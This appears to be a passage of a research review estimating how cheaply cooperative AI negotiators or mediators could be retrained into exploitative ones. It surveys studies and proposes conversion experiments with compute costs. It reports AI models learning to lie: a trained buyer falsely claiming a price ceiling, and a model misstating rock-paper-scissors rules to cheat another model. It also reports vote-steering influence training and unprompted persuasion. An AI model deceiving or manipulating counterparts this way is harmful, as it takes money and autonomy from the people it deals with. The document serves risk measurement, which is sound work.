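| Source of the rise in reward | Neutral Qwen seller | GPT-5.4 seller |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus that used to go to the seller | 0.410 | 0.224 |
| Surplus from additional deals | 0.186 | 0.145 |
| Fewer penalties | 0.158 | 0.313 |
| Total | 0.754 | 0.682 |

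About half of the rise in training reward against the Qwen seller, and a third of the rise against GPT-5.4, came at the seller's expense. Against GPT-5.4, the buyer gained more by incurring fewer penalties than by taking from the seller. A tester who treated the training reward as an exploitation score would therefore overstate the harm, with the largest overstatement where the untrained model made the most mistakes.

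The harm per unit of gain was also lower than in the Edinburgh study, where it was above 1 for the trained sellers. Excluding penalties, the Qwen seller lost about 0.69 for every 1 the buyer gained. The seller lost less than the buyer gained because the trained buyer closed deals that used to fail.

### A better bargainer with the same goal

The prompt instructed the buyer to get the lowest price it could and not to treat its budget as a target. The buyer therefore had an adversarial goal before training, but it pursued it badly. When negotiating for the cologne, the untrained buyer opened at $50, then offered $56 and said this was its maximum. The seller accepted, and the buyer saved nothing. The trained buyer offered $10, $25 and then $30, and got the cologne for $30.

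The study therefore measures how much better the model became at pursuing a goal it already had. Converting a mediator would also mean reversing its goal, and these results don't show how much that would add to the cost. They do show that a general model simply told to be greedy can perform far worse than it can after training.

A more specific instruction might have narrowed the gap. The prompt included a sample message from a buyer who is "tight on budget" and asks for a price of $10. The trained buyer opened with almost the same words and the same price, though the sample was about an apple listed at $15. Liu and colleagues did not test an untrained buyer told to open at a fifth of its budget and concede slowly. If it did well, the early part of the training would look like elicitation, and a sentence or two of instruction could replace thousands of practice negotiations.

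The evidence that the trained buyer persuades sellers is weaker than the evidence that it gets better prices. It told the cologne seller that it could "go no higher" than $30, which was false, and the seller gave in. But the seller might have accepted the same offers without that message. Offering prices in a better sequence could also explain why the deal rate held up in the last phase. A tester could separate the effect of the messages from the effect of the offers by keeping the trained buyer's offers and replacing its messages with neutral ones, as Wongkamjan and colleagues did when they gave Cicero random messages.

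Liu and colleagues' buyer also learned to profit without knowing the seller's limit. It had to learn from the seller's replies during training, whereas the Edinburgh sellers had trained only with the other side's limit visible. Starting with a mediator's ability to predict limits might still shorten the training, but this general model did well without it.

### A reward that did not produce a harder bargainer

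Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. Bergemann and colleagues first trained two smaller Qwen3 models to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had conducted with itself, then trained them with GRPO against GPT-4.1. Imitation raised the 8-billion-parameter buyer's share of the surplus in completed deals from 22.4% to 40.8%, though the buyer closed fewer deals. Reinforcement learning restored the deal rate but cut the buyer's share to 20.4%, slightly below its starting point. The pattern was the same against o3-mini, which neither model had faced in training, with the 8-billion-parameter buyer's share rising from 11.2% to 36.1% and then falling to 11.6%.

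Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward. Up to 1.5 of its 2.5 points were for valid and consistent moves, and only one was for the share of the surplus. The surplus part gave zero both for walking away from a bad deal and for accepting one at a loss, so the model had little reason to be selective. Liu and colleagues directly penalized offers above the budget. They also used a larger model and a different opponent, and removed the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, so the reward may not be the only cause.

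A tester who had tried only the method with the weaker result would have concluded that reinforcement learning adds nothing to a model's ability to exploit. The imitation stage also shows that demonstrations from another model can make a buyer much tougher without human transcripts or practice against an opponent.

### What the run would cost

Liu and colleagues trained the buyer through Tinker, a fine-tuning service from the AI company Thinking Machines. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the service uses LoRA and runs on the company's own hardware, so customers need no GPUs of their own. Customers pay for each token (a word or part of a word) that the models read, write or train on.

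The published settings allow a high estimate, which assumes that every negotiation lasts all six rounds, every message reaches the 300-token limit and each side's prompt takes 1,500 tokens. If the service processes each round separately, the two models together read 37,800 tokens and write 3,600 per negotiation, and the buyer trains on 19,800. The table multiplies these figures by 30,720 negotiations. The first row uses January 2026 rates from SkillsMP's *Tinker Training Cost Calculator*. Tinker retired the study's model in June 2026, so the other rows use rates for two models of similar size from Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing*.

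| Model | Reading | Writing | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, January 2026 | $139 | $33 | $219 | $391 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | $209 | $50 | $241 | $500 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | $522 | $148 | $716 | $1,386 |

The messages in the published transcripts are much shorter than 300 tokens, and the service charges less for text it has recently processed, so the actual bill was probably lower. Even the highest figure is close to the upper estimate for one full Edinburgh run. The estimate leaves out failed runs and staff time.

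## Shared reward against selfish reward in the same game

The Edinburgh sellers and the buyer of Amazon products all started as general models. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025), a study from Mila, comes closer to testing what cooperative training contributes. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, also a general model, in the same game under two different rewards. One version's reward was the sum of both players' points, and the other's was only its own points. They did not retrain the cooperative version to be selfish, but their scores and computing costs are enough to design that experiment and estimate its price.

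### One round of Trust-and-Split

In their game, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. The program first gives each player a different private hand: rock, paper or scissors. Coins are worth 10 points each to the player with the winning hand and 1 point each to the other. Neither player can see the other's hand, so each sends a message. Both then propose, at the same time, how many coins to keep. If a player proposes p coins and the other proposes q, the first player receives

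coins = 10 × p / max(10, p + q)

Both players get what they proposed if the proposals add up to ten or less. Otherwise the program divides the coins in proportion to the proposals. It then reveals both hands and both proposals, so the players learn of any lie about a hand before the next round.

Suppose Alice has rock and Bob has scissors. Alice proposes to keep all ten coins, and the result depends on what Bob proposes.

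| Bob's proposal | Alice's coins | Alice's points | Bob's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 67 | 3 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 5 |

Bob gains 5 points by asking for everything, and Alice loses 50. If he also convinced her that he had the winning hand, she might ask for nothing. He would then get all ten coins, worth 10 points to him, and she would lose 100. The pair earns the most when both tell the truth and the player with the winning hand takes every coin. Each player has the winning hand half the time on average, so each would earn an average of 50 points per round.

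### What the two rewards produced

Piche and colleagues trained each agent with eight random seeds and scored it over 256 games per seed. The table compares their results with the average points per round that the rules imply if cooperators always divide the coins as described and selfish agents always propose ten.

| Pairing | Implied by the rules | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 50 each | 49.9 each |
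| Two selfish agents | 27.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Cooperator and selfish agent | 25 and 52.5 | 17.5 and 50.6 |

The cooperators lost more to selfish agents than the rules imply. If the selfish agents always proposed ten, the scores mean that a cooperator with the winning hand received about 3.4 coins on average instead of 5. It may have believed false claims about the hands or asked for too little for some other reason.

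The selfish agent scored 0.7 points more than an agent in a cooperative pair, and its partner scored 32.4 points less. The partner therefore lost about 46 points for each point the selfish agent gained, but this ratio is unreliable because the gain is so small. The gap between the two players' points is a better exploitation score for this game. It is 0 when the coins always go to the player who values them more, 33.1 in the mixed pairs, and 55 when a liar gets every coin in every round.

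Similar pairings had already produced this pattern in much smaller networks. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found that agents trained on shared rewards did well with each other but never learned to retaliate against selfish agents, which exploited them.

Selfish reward led to greedy play in every model family that Piche and colleagues tried. The Llama and Gemma models became greedy directly, while the Qwen models briefly earned more reward than greedy play gives before becoming greedy too. The Qwen models may have first learned who should get the coins and only later learned to take them anyway. If so, a model trained to cooperate has already learned the first of the two steps toward exploitation.

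### Learning to exploit a larger model

In another experiment, Piche and colleagues trained the Qwen model against GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights stayed fixed, using Qwen's own points as the reward. The Qwen model did badly at first. After about 50 training steps it began to exploit its opponent, and the gap between their scores kept growing. If each step used one batch of 64 games, the exploitation began after about 3,200 games.

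The Qwen model learned to misstate the rules of rock-paper-scissors. When it had scissors and GPT-OSS-120B had rock, it would say that scissors beat rock, that it therefore valued the coins more, and that GPT-OSS-120B should propose less for itself. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. Its written reasoning covered the arithmetic of the split but not the possibility that the other player might be deceiving it.

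This form of exploitation required no skill at predicting what the opponent wanted. The false statement was also easy to check, and GPT-OSS-120B ran at its low reasoning setting, so it might have caught the lie with more reasoning. GPT-5 nano, also at a low setting, resisted for longer, and exploitation began after about 150 steps, though this could be chance because there was only one training run.

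The selfish agents that trained against each other told the truth about their hands and then asked for all the coins. Lying gained them nothing because their partner proposed ten coins regardless of what they said. The model that trained against GPT-OSS-120B could gain coins by lying, and it learned to do so. The practice opponent can therefore affect which kind of exploitation a converted model learns and how quickly it learns.

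### A reward for reciprocity

Piche and colleagues wanted an agent that cooperates without being easy to exploit. They adapted Advantage Alignment, the method that Duque and colleagues had developed for small networks. An advantage measures how much better a player does after a particular action than it does on average in comparable games. Here the comparison is with other games in which the program deals the same hands. Let Aₜ be the agent's own advantage in round t and Bₜ the other player's. The training program reinforces the agent's action in proportion to

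creditₜ = Aₜ + βγ × Bₜ × (γAₜ₋₁ + γ²Aₜ₋₂ + …)

The first term is the ordinary selfish one. The sum in brackets measures how well the agent has done in earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting most. The second term reinforces actions that help the other player if the agent has done well, and actions that hurt the other player if it has done badly. β sets the weight of this second term, and γ, slightly below 1, sets how quickly earlier rounds lose influence.

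Take a round in which the agent has the losing hand and proposes nothing for itself. Suppose this costs it 5 points and gives the other player 50. In training, the program divides points by 100, so A is −0.05 and B is 0.5. For Trust-and-Split, the researchers used β = 2 and γ = 0.96. If the only earlier round had gone well, with an advantage of 0.5, the credit is

−0.05 + 2 × 0.96 × 0.5 × (0.96 × 0.5) = 0.41

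Training therefore makes the generous proposal more likely. If the earlier round had gone badly, with an advantage of −0.5, the credit would be −0.51 and training would make the proposal less likely. With β at zero, the credit is −0.05 whatever happened in the earlier round, and the method becomes ordinary selfish training.

Duque and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the other player learns to maximise its own return and chooses an action more often when it expects a higher return from it. An agent can therefore change the other player's behaviour by changing the return that player gets from each action. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, their agents learned something close to tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's previous move.

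In Trust-and-Split, reciprocal agents averaged 41.6 points each when paired with each other. Against selfish agents they earned 26.2 to their opponents' 30.0, a small deficit and far smaller than the cooperators'. Against cooperators they earned 44.9 to their partners' 37.1, which looks like mild exploitation.

These averages include two seeds, out of eight, in which training failed and the agents became greedy. If the agents from those two seeds earned 27.5 in games with their own copies, those from the other six must have averaged about 46.3. The failed seeds may also explain most of the apparent exploitation of cooperators. If their agents treated cooperators as the ordinary selfish agents did, agents from the other six seeds earned about 43.0 with cooperators, who earned about 43.6.

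Piche and colleagues trace the failures to the probabilities used in training, which drifted away from those of the text the model had generated. This made the updates unreliable, and the model stopped following the required format. Duque and colleagues proved that the method's added term vanishes at an equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its strategy alone. Mutual greed is an equilibrium in Trust-and-Split, so the method cannot move two greedy players away from it. The method also did not transfer easily to a different model, and all three attempts with Olmo3 7B broke down after about 400 steps.

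### Why a selfish learner came to cooperate

The researchers then trained a new selfish agent against a fixed reciprocal one. The selfish agent was rewarded only for its own points, as in the experiment with GPT-OSS-120B, but this time it learned to cooperate.

The payoffs explain why. When Bob asks for every coin with a losing hand, he gains 5 points. Suppose Alice then punishes him for one round by asking for every coin. If she has the losing hand, he gets 50 points instead of 100. If she has the winning hand, he loses nothing, because she would have taken all the coins anyway. Bob therefore gains 5 points and loses an average of 25. In one published game, the reciprocal agent punished a greedy opponent in round 7 and went back to cooperating in round 9, after the opponent had started cooperating again.

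A selfish reward doesn't always produce selfish behaviour, which matters for measuring conversion. If a tester tried to convert a mediator by training it with a selfish reward against only reciprocal opponents, the mediator might still look cooperative at the end. It could then exploit a more trusting counterpart after a little more training.

### The missing experiment

The missing step is to retrain the cooperative model with its own points as the reward and count the training steps it needs to reach a set level of exploitation. Repeating this with the original Qwen model would provide the comparison with a general model.

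Gaps of 25 and 40 points would be useful thresholds. An agent can reach 25 by telling the truth about its hand and then asking for everything. A gap of 40 is more than the selfish agents achieved against cooperators and would probably require lying as well. The training opponent should be a fixed cooperator from a different seed. Saved copies from early in each run would play a fixed panel that includes that cooperator, GPT-OSS-120B and a reciprocal agent, since results can vary a great deal between opponents. A single run from each starting point would not be enough, because the reciprocal agent failed in two of eight seeds.

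The original model would also start at a disadvantage unrelated to cooperation, because it has never played the game, while the cooperator has learned the format, the message stage and how hands relate to coin values. The comparison therefore needs a third starting point, a model that has practiced as much as the cooperator with the same hands and messages but was rewarded only for correctly stating who has the winning hand.

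If the cooperator reaches the threshold in 20 steps, the practised model in 50 and the original in 100 (invented numbers), cooperative training itself made conversion faster. This would support treating mediators as a special risk. If the cooperator and the practised model both need 20, the advantage comes from knowing the game, and any training in negotiation would have the same effect. If all three need about the same number, neither kind of practice made a difference.

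The cooperator might also be the slowest to become selfish. Its average of 49.9 out of a possible 50 suggests that it almost never proposes taking coins when it has the losing hand, so selfish training would have few greedy proposals to reinforce, and each one earns only 5 extra points. The tester should therefore repeat the run with a few demonstrations of greedy play before concluding that cooperative training protects the model. Such protection matters little if the original model is public, because an adversary can start from that instead. When the cooperative training is a separate LoRA adapter, as it was here, an adversary who has the adapter and the base model can leave the adapter out.

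*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives some reason to expect that converting the cooperator will take little training. It found that later fine-tuning tends to pull a model back towards its behaviour before alignment training, and that more deeply aligned models return faster. However, a fast return would only bring the cooperator roughly back to the original model. To need less training than the original, the cooperator would have to keep something useful from its cooperative training, such as the habit of asking about the other player's hand.

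Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, made the opposite switch, from a selfish reward to a moral one. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, using its own points as the reward for 500 episodes and a moral reward for the next 500. One moral reward was the two players' combined points, and another penalised betraying a player who had just cooperated. The model lost some of its selfish behaviour during training, and in later tests it played much like models trained on a moral reward throughout. But those models had 1,000 episodes of moral training, twice as many as the switched model, so the comparison doesn't show whether the selfish start slowed it down. That would require comparing the models after the same number of moral episodes. A test of conversion should avoid this problem by counting steps from when the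 selfish reward begins.

An older experiment switched from cooperative to adversarial training, but with small networks and for only one member of a team. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a team that shared information to cover an area or find paths, then replaced one member with a self-interested agent. That agent learned to send misleading messages and outperformed the team. The experiment was designed to test whether manipulation would emerge, and did not measure whether the team's training had made it easier to learn.

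The choice of original model also affects the result. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven model families at successive stages of training, with copies of each model playing repeated dilemmas for 200 rounds. The versions with instruction or preference training cooperated less on average when they could see more of the past rounds. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct has already had such training, so the tester should start every arm from this version and give each arm the same amount of history.

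### What it would cost

The appendix to the Mila study gives the computing time for each seed on a single Nvidia H100 processor.

| Training in or around Trust-and-Split | Hours per seed |
|---|---|
| Selfish or reciprocal agent, practising with copies of itself | about 48 |
| Selfish agent against GPT-OSS-120B | about 56 |
| Selfish agent against a fixed reciprocal agent | about 12 |

The 56 hours cover the whole run, but exploitation began after about 50 steps, so reaching that point may have taken much less time. Even the whole run used less than a third of the 192 GPU-hours that one full Edinburgh run took, though the processors and models differ.

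If the tester in the missing experiment trained eight cooperators and eight practised models for 48 hours each, then ran eight 12-hour conversions from each of the three starting points, the experiment would take 1,056 GPU-hours. Renting the processors the Edinburgh team used costs $2.29 to $6.50 an hour, so the total would be about $2,400 to $6,900. The 12 hours assumes that training against a cooperator takes no longer than training against a reciprocal agent. The labour should also be modest, because Piche and colleagues have released their code and switching from shared to selfish reward changes only the reward function.

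### Starting from the reciprocal agent

A cooperator that gives way to everyone is a poor stand-in for a mediator built to resist manipulation. The reciprocal agent may be a better stand-in and would make a useful fourth starting point.

A model that already takes all the coins when the other player has been greedy might need less training to convert than the cooperator. Selfish training would only have to extend this behaviour to partners who haven't been greedy, and it would have plenty of greedy proposals to reinforce.

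Copies of the reciprocal agent, however, would punish each other for greed. If they practised together on selfish reward, each would lose points by defecting, so they might keep cooperating for a long time. A fixed cooperator would not punish greed, so the same agent might turn greedy quickly when practising against one. The tester should therefore convert the agent under both conditions. A large difference between the results would mean that the agent's apparent resistance came from its practice opponents.

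The result might not apply outside games of this kind. *Pedagogical Games* (2026) reports that training a model with explicit moral rewards on numerical games reduced harmful actions by up to 35% in unrelated interactive settings. The reduction appeared after training on public goods games, in which a group shares the benefits of what its members contribute, but not after training on two-player reciprocity games. A reciprocal agent's habits may therefore be tied to the game where it learned them.

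### Whether the reward teaches a model to read others

The cooperators in Trust-and-Split don't need much skill at reading people, because during training each partner reliably tells them which hand it has. A mediator has to infer what the parties want, using statements that are incomplete and sometimes misleading. The reward it trains on may determine whether it learns to do this.

In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied games such as Werewolf and Avalon, in which players with hidden roles argue and vote. Training on wins alone was unstable, and in Werewolf the average reward reached about 0.88 but ended near 0.38. When they instead rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for correctly identifying hidden roles or teams, its accuracy rose from about 55% to 78% in Avalon and from 46% to 65% in Werewolf.

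The Assassin role in Avalon was an exception. If the evil side fails to win through missions, the Assassin can still win the game by identifying a player called Merlin. An agent that always played the Assassin improved steadily when rewarded only for winning, while agents in three other roles did not. It also wrote shorter messages, often just agreeing with others until the final decision. Winning as the Assassin depends largely on one correct inference, so the game's result is a fairly direct reward for working out other players' roles.

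Zhang and colleagues also trained an agent in a version of Werewolf, rewarding it for drawing votes away from the werewolf and towards an innocent player of its choice. Its success rate rose by 28.7% with DeepSeek-7B, 11.8% with Qwen2.5-7B and only 2.1% with Qwen3-4B. The researchers describe influence as a dual-use ability and warn that rewarding only the intended effect of a message can produce effective but misaligned influence.

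An experiment with prompts alone suggests that the skills of tracking hidden roles and planning one's influence on others can depend on each other. Playing for the innocent side, Qwen3-4B won 21% of its games without help, 12% when told to plan its influence, and 34% when told to do both. For Qwen2.5-7B, though, the instruction to plan its influence was enough by itself to raise wins from 24% to 33%.

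These results make it more plausible that a mediator trained to predict people accurately would give an adversary a head start. They leave open whether profit alone could teach the same skill. The Edinburgh sellers improved with profit as their only reward, but they faced only one opponent and their reward rose with every cent, whereas a Werewolf player gets a single win or loss that depends on many people's decisions.

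The Werewolf tasks would also allow a closer test of mediators than Trust-and-Split does. The tester would take a model trained only to identify hidden roles, reward it for steering votes towards an innocent player, and count the training steps until it reached a set success rate. For comparison, the tester would give the original model the same training. Using AI models with fixed weights for all the players would make the test cheap and repeatable, but it wouldn't show whether the same messages would change how people vote.

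## How much of the score belongs to the counterpart

An exploitation score always depends partly on the opponent. For example, the trained buyer of Amazon products did far worse against a seller that refused almost every offer than against a neutral one. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each side contributes in a tournament of 1,049 games among fifteen AI agents.

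In each game, one agent asks for money and the other holds $100. The asker plays a fundraiser and may appeal to emotion, urgency or logic, but its instructions forbid threats, coercion and deception. The holder's instructions say that it won the money in a lottery and may give some away if that seems reasonable, but should prioritize keeping it. Each side writes up to ten messages, and another model records any dollar amount the holder commits to in its replies.

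The holder gets nothing in return, so a tester can treat giving nothing as the fair outcome and use the share of the $100 the holder gives away as the exploitation score. The average score was about 21%. Holders gave nothing in 47% of games and everything in 11%.

### Separating the asker from the holder

If an asker gets $60 in one game, it may be persuasive, or the holder may be easy to persuade. A round robin can separate these explanations because every agent meets every other in both roles. Suppose two askers each play several games against two holders, with these average transfers (invented numbers):

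| | Asker 1 | Asker 2 | Holder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder A | $10 | $20 | $15 |
| Holder B | $60 | $90 | $75 |
| Asker's average | $35 | $55 | $45 |

One holder's average is $30 below the overall average of $45 and the other's is $30 above it, while the askers' averages are $10 below and $10 above. Adding these effects to the overall average predicts a transfer of $85 when asker 2 meets holder B (45 + 30 + 10). The actual average is $90, so this pairing adds $5. The other three pairings are also $5 above or below their predictions. Squaring the three effects gives 900, 100 and 25, so the holder accounts for 88% of the variance, the asker for 10% and the pairing for 2%. Each pair has to play more than once to distinguish a pairing effect from luck.

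Researchers who study pairs of people call this approach the Social Relations Model. The tutorial *Methods and Software for the Multilevel Social Relations Model* (2019) applies it to advice within an organisation. After allowing for factors such as a shared boss, the tutorial attributes 43% of the variance to the person asked, 23% to the person asking and 34% to the pair.

The split was far more lopsided in the tournament, where the holder explained 47% of the variance, the asker 2% and the pairing 3%. The rest was variation between games played by the same pair. Holders' average losses ranged from nothing for Grok 4.1 Fast to 83.5% for a version of Qwen3-8B that the team had fine-tuned to persuade. Askers' average takings ranged only from 9.1% to 31.9%, and even that range overstates their differences, because the lowest figure comes from the original Qwen3-8B, whose connection failed in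 35 games that counted as no transfer. It took about 18% in its other games.

A few unusual agents account for much of the holders' share. Three holders almost never gave anything away, and two agents that the team had fine-tuned gave away a lot.

| Agents included | Games | Holder's share of variance | Asker's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fifteen | 1,049 | 47% | 2% |
| Without the three strongest holders | 839 | 41% | 3% |
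| Without the two fine-tuned agents | 779 | 29% | 2% |
| Without either group | 599 | 22% | 4% |

In the last row, the holder still matters about five times as much as the asker, though the 95% interval for that ratio runs from 1.4 to 8.9. These percentages depend on which agents are in the group, so adding one very generous holder would raise the holder's share even if the game stayed the same.

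*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of the same imbalance in ordinary sales, using nine models that haggled over cars, electronics and houses. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, the average discount varied by only 2.6% depending on which model was buying, but when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, it varied by up to 14.9% depending on which model was selling. GPT-3.5 was the weakest negotiator of the nine, so the comparison might differ with a stronger model in the fixed role.

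The asker's small share shows that these fifteen askers got similar results under these rules, not that persuasion has no effect. The team also had the askers raise money for one identifiable person in half the games and for a group in the other half. This changed the messages a great deal, but the average transfer was 19.8% for one person and 22.0% for a group, a difference that could easily be chance. All of these appeals were supposed to be honest, and askers that were free to lie, like the model that misstated the rules in Trust-and-Split, might have differed more.

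Sadab and colleagues acknowledge that telling holders to keep the money could also have inflated their share, and they did not run the tournament with a neutral instruction. Some of the variation between holders may reflect how strictly each model follows the instruction to keep the money.

### Refusing the first request

Holders that more often refused the opening request tended to lose less over the whole tournament (rank correlation −0.73). A large first gift usually led to further gifts. When the first gift was $5 or less, the holder went on to give everything in 4% of games, compared with 80% when it was between $25 and $50. Some holders did well without refusing often. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused only 27% of opening requests but gave away just 10.8% of its money, because its first gifts were small.

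Refusal was less useful in an earlier tournament with the same basic game. Sakhawat and Sadab (2026, *AREG*) ran 280 games among eight models and found that explicit refusals were associated with slightly worse defence, and requests for proof or credentials with better defence. They looked at language over whole games, and a holder under sustained pressure has more occasions to refuse, so the two findings may be compatible.

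Training a model to persuade can make it much worse at refusing. Sadab and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 8,000 dialogues about subjects such as charity, health and finance. The assistant does the persuading in all of them, so it almost never turns down a request. As a holder, the fine-tuned model gave away 83.5% of its money, compared with 12.4% for the original. Its average gift on the first turn rose from $4.71 to $29.78. As an asker it took 19.8%, barely more than the original took when its connection worked, so the training did little for the skill it was meant to improve.

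The lack of refusals in the data may not be the only reason. The team also added a short empathetic opening to most of the assistant's messages, and a model trained to open warmly may be less likely to open with a refusal. The study had no comparison model trained on dialogues with refusals, which would have helped to settle this. The original model also ran through a commercial service, while the fine-tuned one ran as a compressed local copy, but this seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

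A standard safety test would probably miss the change, because it checks whether a model refuses harmful requests, and asking for a donation is not harmful. Other work suggests that harmless training can make models more compliant in general. *DataShield* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning on harmless data, models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones but were more inclined to comply with the harmful ones.

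Persuasion training can also make a model try to persuade when nobody has asked it to. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on truthful arguments about uncontroversial topics. The model then tried to win the user over to the theory in 59% of conversations about conspiracy theories, up from 23%. They counted attempts, so the result doesn't show that the model became more convincing.

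A conversion test needs to score the converted model both when it presses its opponent and when its opponent presses it. Fine-tuning a mediator on sales transcripts might produce an agent that presses weak opponents harder but gives in to anyone who presses back. Because each side in bargaining can gain from the other, a single average score could hide both changes.

### Conversion with a few hundred demonstrations

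Sadab and colleagues also used distillation, training a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to imitate other models' output separately for each role. The asker was trained on 595 messages that two DeepSeek models wrote in games where they obtained money. The holder was trained on 842 messages that two Grok models wrote in games where the asker got nothing.

Training raised the asker's average takings from 43.6% to 68.0% against two small holders that were not used in training. Among conversions with before-and-after scores, this is one of those that took the least training. It used no reinforcement learning and at most about 400 updates to the model, whereas the Amazon buyer was trained in tens of thousands of negotiations. As with that buyer, the prompt had already told the model to get money, so the 595 messages improved how it asked and did not change its goal.

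The size of the gain is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 8.9 to 39.8 points from 48 matched pairs of games. An earlier run with 24 pairs, which replaced one of the two holders with another small model, gave a gain of 15.4 points that could have been due to chance. The averages are noisy because most of these games ended with the holder giving either nothing or everything. Narrowing the interval to about five points either side of the estimate would take roughly 460 pairs.

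The choice of saved copy also mattered. Over three passes through the data, the model became worse at predicting the DeepSeek models' messages in games held back from training, but better at getting money. Following the usual practice of keeping the copy with the lowest prediction error would have meant testing a less persuasive copy and overestimating the conversion cost.

Training the holder had a much larger effect. Its average losses fell from 94.8% to 1.0%, and it did better in all 48 matched pairs. But this was one small model trained once, and other attempts to teach resistance have had mixed results. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) trained six models on 400 examples each to resist persuasion. The training helped a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model far more than the 7-billion-parameter version. For the smaller Qwen and one of the Llama models, a plain instruction worked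 better.

Refusal is also unusually easy to reward in this game, because a holder that rejects every offer keeps all its money, whereas a rice buyer who did so would get no rice. The trained holder's result is therefore little help in learning how to train a good bargainer, but the holder can serve as an opponent at the extreme end of the scale.

### One conversion, three different results

The original and trained askers each played both the original and trained holders. The table also includes their results against the two unfamiliar holders. The last column shows the gain divided by the original asker's shortfall from 100%, so a rise from 90% to 95% would count as half.

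| Holder | Original asker took | Trained asker took | Gain in points | Share of remaining room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-4B | 90.6% | 99.0% | 8.4 | 89% |
| Two unfamiliar small models | 43.6% | 68.0% | 24.4 | 43% |
| Trained Qwen3-4B | 0.0% | 2.1% | 2.1 | 2% |

The same 595 messages produced all three gains. A tester would call the conversion negligible after using only the trained holder, but serious after using the two unfamiliar models. Against the original holder, a ceiling effect limited the possible gain to 9.4 points, however good the asker became. The trained holder gives almost nothing to either asker, which produces a floor effect.

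Dividing by the remaining room doesn't solve this, because it makes the conversion look most severe against the holder that was already losing nearly everything. With that holder, a one-point error in the final score would also move the result by about 11 percentage points.

The conversion cost varies with the counterpart even more than the gain does. Suppose the tester sets the threshold at half of the $100. The asker passes it against the original holder before any training, so the cost is zero. Against the two unfamiliar models, 595 messages are enough. The converted asker never gets near the threshold against the trained holder, and the tester might report that the conversion had failed.

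An average starting score near the middle doesn't guarantee a good panel. A panel of half original holders and half trained ones would give the original asker an average of 45.3%, close to its 43.6% against the unfamiliar models. But training would raise that average by only about 5 points instead of 24, because the original holders already give up almost everything before the asker is trained, and the trained holders give up almost nothing even afterward. The tester needs to check the starting score against each opponent separately.

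### Choosing the panel

The counterpart generally affects a model's score more than its ranking. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter persuader against one simulated listener, Qwen3-14B. The persuader won full agreement in 52% of conversations with that listener, and in 75% with GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% with Claude Haiku 4.5, neither of which was used in training. It did better than the untrained models in the comparison with all three listeners.

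*SocialGym* (2026), a set of social games for language models, uses Elo ratings, which already adjust for each opponent's strength. Calculating a model's rating from games against only one group of opponents (strong, middling or weak) changed it by 8 points on average, or about one percentage point in the chance of winning an even match. This fits the small pairing effect in the fundraising tournament.

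The task can affect a ranking more than the counterpart does. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) tested fifteen models on nine persuasion tests. When the simulated listener was replaced in two of the tests, the new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.77 and 0.83. Rankings from different tests correlated at only about 0.25 on average, partly because some models refused the more manipulative tasks. The paper excludes tournaments because their results depend on who else takes part, and it warns that a weak listener can hide differences between strong persuaders.

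A stable ranking is enough to choose the best persuader but not to measure conversion cost, which depends on when a score crosses a fixed threshold. The panel therefore needs several opponents that lose a moderate amount to the unconverted model. These may be hard to find, since only four of the fifteen holders in the fundraising tournament lost between 20% and 80% of their money on average, and one of those was a model the team had fine-tuned. First-turn refusals offer a quick way to search, since twenty opening exchanges per agent ranked the holders by their later losses about as well as forty did.

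Moderate opponents show the effect of training most clearly, but they may not resemble the ones a converted model would meet. The panel should therefore also include opponents that hold firmly to their positions, and the tester should report the result for each opponent separately. If the aim is to estimate harm to people, the panel also needs human opponents. Models with published weights are the safest choice for the fixed part of the panel, because a company can change or withdraw a commercial model between the first test and the second.

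## Measuring exploitation of human counterparts

People may respond to a converted model differently than an AI panel would. In the Edinburgh study, AI buyers that faced one of the trained sellers paid slightly more than their own limit on average, which few people would knowingly do with their own money. People also turn down offers they consider unfair, even when refusing leaves them worse off, and they may treat a machine more harshly than another person.

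Tests on people show how they react, but research ethics limits what the tests can measure. A tester can't let a model cheat someone out of their savings to find out whether it could. Experiments therefore measure small losses or changes of opinion, and researchers have to infer larger harms from these results.

### Manipulative tactics and their results

Google DeepMind tested its Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) describe nine experiments covering public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India. They define manipulation as influence that gets around a person's reasoning, for example by exaggerating a danger. They consider the process harmful even when it fails, because it undermines the person's ability to decide. They count an outcome as harmful only if the person changes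 a belief or behavior in a way that goes against their interests.

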